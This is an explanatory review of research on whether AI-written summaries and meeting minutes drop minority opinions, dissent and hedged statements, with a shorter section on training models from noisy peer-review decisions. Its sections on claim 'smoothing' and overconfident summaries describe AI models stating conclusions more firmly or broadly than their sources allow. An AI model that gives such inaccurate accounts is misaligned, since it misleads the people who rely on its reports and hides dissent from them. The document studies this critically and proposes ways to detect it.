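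Models look much stronger when their judgment is scored against experimental results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts a fixed research problem and measured how much computing they needed to reach a given result by choosing experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. TasteVal and TASTE test different skills, so this doesn't show that the labels in TASTE are wrong. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) find a similar divide in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to choose better questions. Nobody can check the choice of a question as quickly as the result of an experiment, so developers still depend on human labels for that skill.

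### When noisy decisions teach a sound standard

Rerunning the review would replace half of the accepted papers, but a model can still learn a good standard from many such decisions. Suppose careful experiments raise a paper's chance of acceptance from 15% to 35%. Committees would then accept about 350 of 1,000 papers with careful experiments and about 150 of 1,000 without. Chance would typically shift that gap of 20 percentage points by only about two points. As with the randomly drawn votes on blurred photographs, the model could learn that careful experiments matter even though no single decision is reliable.

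This works only if the committees' mistakes are unrelated to anything the model can detect. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references. They would agree perfectly and be wrong, and a model trained on their decisions would learn to count references. The NeurIPS experiments can't reveal this kind of bias, because both committees came from the same community.

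Averaging also assumes that the reviewers share a standard. Baig and colleagues classified 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and mistakes like this should cancel out over many cases. In another 21%, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. Training on many such decisions would teach a model a compromise between their priorities, which may be useful but is not a more accurate version of any one researcher's view. Another 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and on those the majority could be mistaken.

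Thousands of noisy decisions may be enough to train a model, but 92 test labels are too few to measure small improvements in it.

A model that had learned the committees' average standard would still behave differently from them if it made the decisions itself. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that other good venues later published more than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014. A paper with a 40% chance of acceptance by each new committee has a 78% chance of at least one acceptance in three independent attempts. If three conferences used the same model, which predicted that 40% chance, and accepted only papers above 50%, all three would reject the paper. Cortes and Lawrence argue more generally that varied errors can be better than consistent ones, because varied errors keep reviewers from shutting out one type of paper everywhere. A conference could preserve some of that variety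 by accepting the paper in a lottery with a 40% chance, or by leaving borderline papers to people.

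## AI-written summaries and minutes of group discussions

People wrote the rulings, minutes and reviews in the earlier cases, but language models now write many accounts of meetings and consultations. If these accounts leave out minority views and doubt, the omissions could carry over to other AI systems that later learn from the accounts or rely on them.

### A thousand opinions in one summary

The most direct test is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which studied summaries of public opinion meant for policymakers. It used ten questions, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone. For each question, a separate group of 300 people in the US answered in their own words. Five models summarised samples of the answers, producing 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people, six per summary, then wrote their own opinion on the question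 and rated how well the summary reflected it.

The researchers used 3,600 of these responses to train DeliberationJudge, a small language model. Given a question, one person's opinion and a summary, it estimates on a scale from 0 to 1 how well the summary represents that opinion. Its scores correlated at about 0.5 with people's own ratings, which was better than the general-purpose models the researchers tried but far from exact.

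To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions. One asked whether the Trump administration's tariff policy would help or harm the US economy and society, and the other asked how AI had changed people's lives. They identified minority opinions in two ways:

- Self-report: participants said whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. "Yes" counted as a minority opinion, while "no" and "I'm not sure" did not.
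- Automatic detection: software converted each opinion into 384 numbers representing its meaning. It grouped the tariff opinions by stance and the AI opinions into eight topics, then picked the tenth of each group that least resembled their nearest neighbours.

The table shows how much lower minority opinions scored than the rest. The last column converts the gap to the five-point scale people used, where one point equals 0.125.

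| Question | How the minority was identified | Gap (0–1 scale) | Gap in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Self-report | Up to 0.08 | Up to 0.6 |
| AI | Self-report | About 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Tariffs | Automatic | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| AI | Automatic | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| All ten questions | Automatic | 0.036 | 0.3 |
| All ten questions | Random group, for comparison | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Self-reported minorities scored lower with every model tested, though the gap was small. Averaged across the ten questions, it ranged from 0.031 to 0.040 depending on the model, so switching between these models would hardly have helped. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since replaced.

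The random groups show that the minority's size doesn't cause the gap. They don't rule out a fault in the scoring, because DeliberationJudge may give unusual opinions low scores even when the summary includes them. To settle this, people who hold those opinions would have to rate the summaries. Some gap is unavoidable in a short summary of 1,000 opinions, and nobody can tell whether the models' gap is unusually large without human-written summaries to compare.

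Neither method picks out the people on the less popular side of a question, who would be the closest equivalent of dissenting judges. Automatic detection looks for unusual reasoning within each side. One of its examples is a person who liked tariffs for restarting conversations about race.

The two methods also identified mostly different people. If the reported overlap is a share of all 1,000 opinions, about 110 people called themselves a minority on tariffs, and 18 of them were among the 108 that the software picked, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

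Self-reported minority opinions often expressed uncertainty, such as a remark that "more data is needed" to judge the tariffs. A summary of the arguments for and against a policy can easily leave out people who haven't decided. The researchers offer this as one reason for the lower scores, but they support it with examples rather than a count. The study is therefore better evidence that summaries underrepresent unusual views than that they leave out uncertainty.

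### What meeting summaries leave out

Research on meeting summaries has mostly measured omissions of any kind. *What's Wrong?* (Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp, 2024) distinguishes total omission, where a summary leaves out a relevant topic, from partial omission, where it mentions the topic without enough detail. Annotators found total omissions in 81% of 200 summaries and partial omissions in 79%. These figures are dated because the summaries came from GPT-3.5 and weaker models. The researchers also built the collection to study errors, so it doesn't show how common errors were in normal use.

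GPT-4 Turbo then identified and explained the errors in each faulty summary, and another copy of the model revised the summary. On a five-point scale, informativeness rose from 2.15 to 3.14, slightly above the 3.05 of human-written summaries. But summaries that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch scored 3.00, so most of the gain probably came from using a better model. The scores don't show how many omissions remained.

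In *MSRS* (2025), people checked meeting summaries that GPT-4o had written with access to all the relevant documents. They found that 60% of the summaries left out several minor details and 35% left out several major ones.

Summaries by newer models leave out less. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (Zhong, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes how Cisco tests summaries for its Webex meeting software. The test compares each summary with a reference list of the meeting's points and decisions. The table shows the share of listed items that the summaries covered.

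| Model | 34 city council meetings | 22 company meetings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 77.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 86.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.6% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.4 (later run) | 84.6% | 92.0% |

These figures are little help in judging whether summaries preserve dissent, because AI models also wrote the reference lists. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each drafted a list from the transcript, and the software combined the two. Human reviewers corrected the lists only for the company meetings. Zhong and colleagues warn of "silent reference loss", in which a summary isn't penalized for omitting a point because the reference list omits it too. Using two models reduces this risk, but if both omit a lone objection, a summary that omits it can still get a perfect score.

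Some methods for reducing omissions may be designed to remove expressions of doubt. Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, had GPT-4o extract facts from a transcript, rank them, and write a summary from the most relevant ones. The median omission score, where higher is worse, fell from 3 to 1 for a collection of academic, business and parliamentary meetings, and from 4 to 1 for simulated ones.

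However, the instructions for the first step are to filter out hedged statements, such as "Maybe we should...". The next step ranks decisions highest and keeps about 40% of the facts overall. A committee member's tentative objection to a plan could disappear at the first step, and the omission score could still improve.

A second model could check for such losses. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), GPT-5 was good at detecting when a conversation summary had missed a speaker's turn or distorted a viewpoint, though one of the weaker models did little better than guessing on most kinds of error. A checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions about certainty, such as whether a summary has dropped words like "may" or "suggests". A committee could run both checks against the transcript before approving its minutes.

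### Summaries that sound surer than their sources

Most direct tests of whether AI summaries lose the caution of the original use research papers instead of meetings. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. It checked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping a quantity such as "75% of patients", moving a result from past to present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

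The study also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', but the relative difference in frequency can be much smaller. If 40% of the experts' summaries contained a broad conclusion, the same odds ratio would give 76% for the models, less than twice as many. This comparison covered only GPT-4 models and DeepSeek. In the larger test on abstracts, summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals.

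Across the models, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although it seemed to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A committee therefore can't assume that telling a model to be accurate will preserve its members' caveats.

All ten models are now out of date, but current ones have a related problem. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) defines "smoothing" as stating a conclusion more firmly or broadly than its sources justify. The researchers had seven AI systems write research reports. For each main conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited sources for support and another searched them for contrary evidence or limits. A model then graded the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

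On one set of questions, the share of conclusions graded 3 or higher was 27% for GPT Sol 5.6, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. No system scored below 22% on any of the four sets. The large differences suggest that a system can avoid smoothing when it condenses many sources. The test is demanding, though, and reports by human experts might also do badly on it.

The Webex test does include meetings, and its judges labeled only 131 of the roughly 9,700 claims they considered inaccurate (1.3%) as changed certainty. But they compared each summary with the reference list, not the transcript. If the list had already turned "we might delay the project" into "the project will be delayed", a summary with the same mistake would pass.

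### Two tools in use, and why minutes are short

Cisco also collects feedback from Webex users, whose positive ratings of AI meeting notes rose from roughly 69% to 81% of all ratings over two months. The ratings are useful evidence that people like the notes, but they can't show that the notes are complete, because someone who missed the meeting can't notice a missing objection. The evaluation also comes from Cisco's own staff, and the council summaries came from a test system that imitates the product, not from councils using it.

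Hospitals also use language models to draft summaries, although of patients' records instead of discussions. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) report in *OmitEHR* that this use is growing and that omission is the most common failure in evaluations. Their software flags possible omissions for $0.03 to $0.13 per summary.

A hospital wants every important fact in the summary, but a committee or company board may want its minutes to leave things out. *Robert's Rules of Order*, a widely used American manual for running meetings, tells secretaries to record mainly what a meeting did, not what members said. One reason is that members may raise a half-formed worry more readily if nobody will quote it later.

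Another reason is legal exposure. In a lawsuit, the other side may be able to obtain a company's minutes and use one director's passing remark as evidence that the board knew of a risk. Minutes that are too thin are also dangerous, because the board may need to prove that it considered the risk. A common compromise is to record the subject discussed and the main factors the directors weighed, without saying who argued what.

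AI note-taking makes this compromise harder to keep. The software usually needs a recording or transcript, so even if the final minutes are brief, the company has a much fuller record until it deletes it. Deleting the transcript, where the law allows it, limits the legal exposure but also destroys the only record of the dissent.

A group could instead tell the model to include objections without names. The model might write that two members opposed the plan because of its cost, much as the Federal Reserve refers to "a few" participants in its minutes. The members would then decide how much disagreement to record. If they leave that choice to the model, they may approve the minutes without noticing that an objection is missing.

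### Human minute-takers omit things too

Machine-written minutes may still be better than human ones if a human note-taker would leave out more. Tian, Zhang and Karger (2020), in *A System for Interleaving Discussion and Summarization in Online Collaboration*, note that groups often leave the job to one person, which can worsen bias if others feel uncomfortable changing the first draft.

One tool links each summary to the comments it condenses and lets anyone revise it. In one experiment, about 16 people wrote a proposal with this tool and a similar number used Google Docs. Those with the linked summaries were more likely to feel that the process had included their ideas, and independent readers found their proposal less biased. Only one group used each tool, so the differences could come from the people in each group. Linking each statement in AI-written minutes to the transcript would give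 members a similar way to check the minutes.

Outside meetings, human summaries still seem better than AI ones. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people rank human summaries against those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without knowing which was which. The human summary ranked higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. Human summaries were rated more informative and more faithful to the source, while those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were rated more coherent. Readers who judge minutes by how well they flow could therefore prefer the less complete version.

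None of these studies measures how much dissent human and AI minute-takers omit from the same meeting. Peters and Chin-Yee come closest by comparing how much caution human and AI summaries lose, but their experts were summarising published articles. A secretary who has to keep the chair and members content has more reason than those experts to leave out an argument.

### Could omissions build up?

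The fear is that AI-written summaries could create a feedback loop. A model leaves a view out of a summary, and a later model that learns from the summary underestimates how common the view is. The later model gives the view even less space in its own summaries.

The opinion study supports the first step, subject to the reservations about its scoring. Evidence for the second step is indirect. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model usually judged a paper's main result stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. This shows that a condensed source can make a model's account more confident, but the test covered one model and a few journals and involved no training on the abstracts. No study here tests the third step.

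Omissions would build up only if models learned mainly from earlier summaries. Suppose 20% of a committee's members hold a view, and each summary cuts that view's share of the discussion by a fifth.

| What each new summary draws on | The view's share after many rounds |
|---|---|
| New discussions only | 16% |
| Half new discussions, half the previous summary | 13% |
| The previous summary only | Close to 0% (7% after five rounds) |

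A model that writes minutes works from what people have just said, so its situation should usually resemble the first row, where there is still a loss but it doesn't grow. The last row is more relevant to a model that answers questions about a committee from its old minutes, or that simulates its members.

People can pass on mistakes in the same way. The introduction to the 2025 opinion study lists bias from the order of the opinions among its findings, although the study's test found no consistent effect of order. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), a paper on AI in public debate, repeats the claim that order matters. It may rely on an earlier version of the study with different results, but a model trained on the 2026 paper would still learn the claim without the test that contradicts it.

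Lin and colleagues' hospital software learned which facts matter from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models came into wide use, so machine-written records did not set its standard. However, it may not flag a type of fact that those clinicians routinely left out. Committees could at least label AI-written minutes so that developers can exclude them or give them less weight.

Researchers could use the Federal Reserve's released transcripts both to test for the loop and to compare human and AI minute-takers. They could have a model write minutes from the transcripts of old meetings, then count how many of the members' objections appear in those minutes and in the official ones. They could then train one copy of a small model on each set of minutes and a third on the transcripts, and have all three estimate how divided the committee was at meetings left out of the training data.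 If the copy trained on AI-written minutes reported the least disagreement, and wrote minutes showing even less when given a new transcript, that would be the first direct evidence of a loop.
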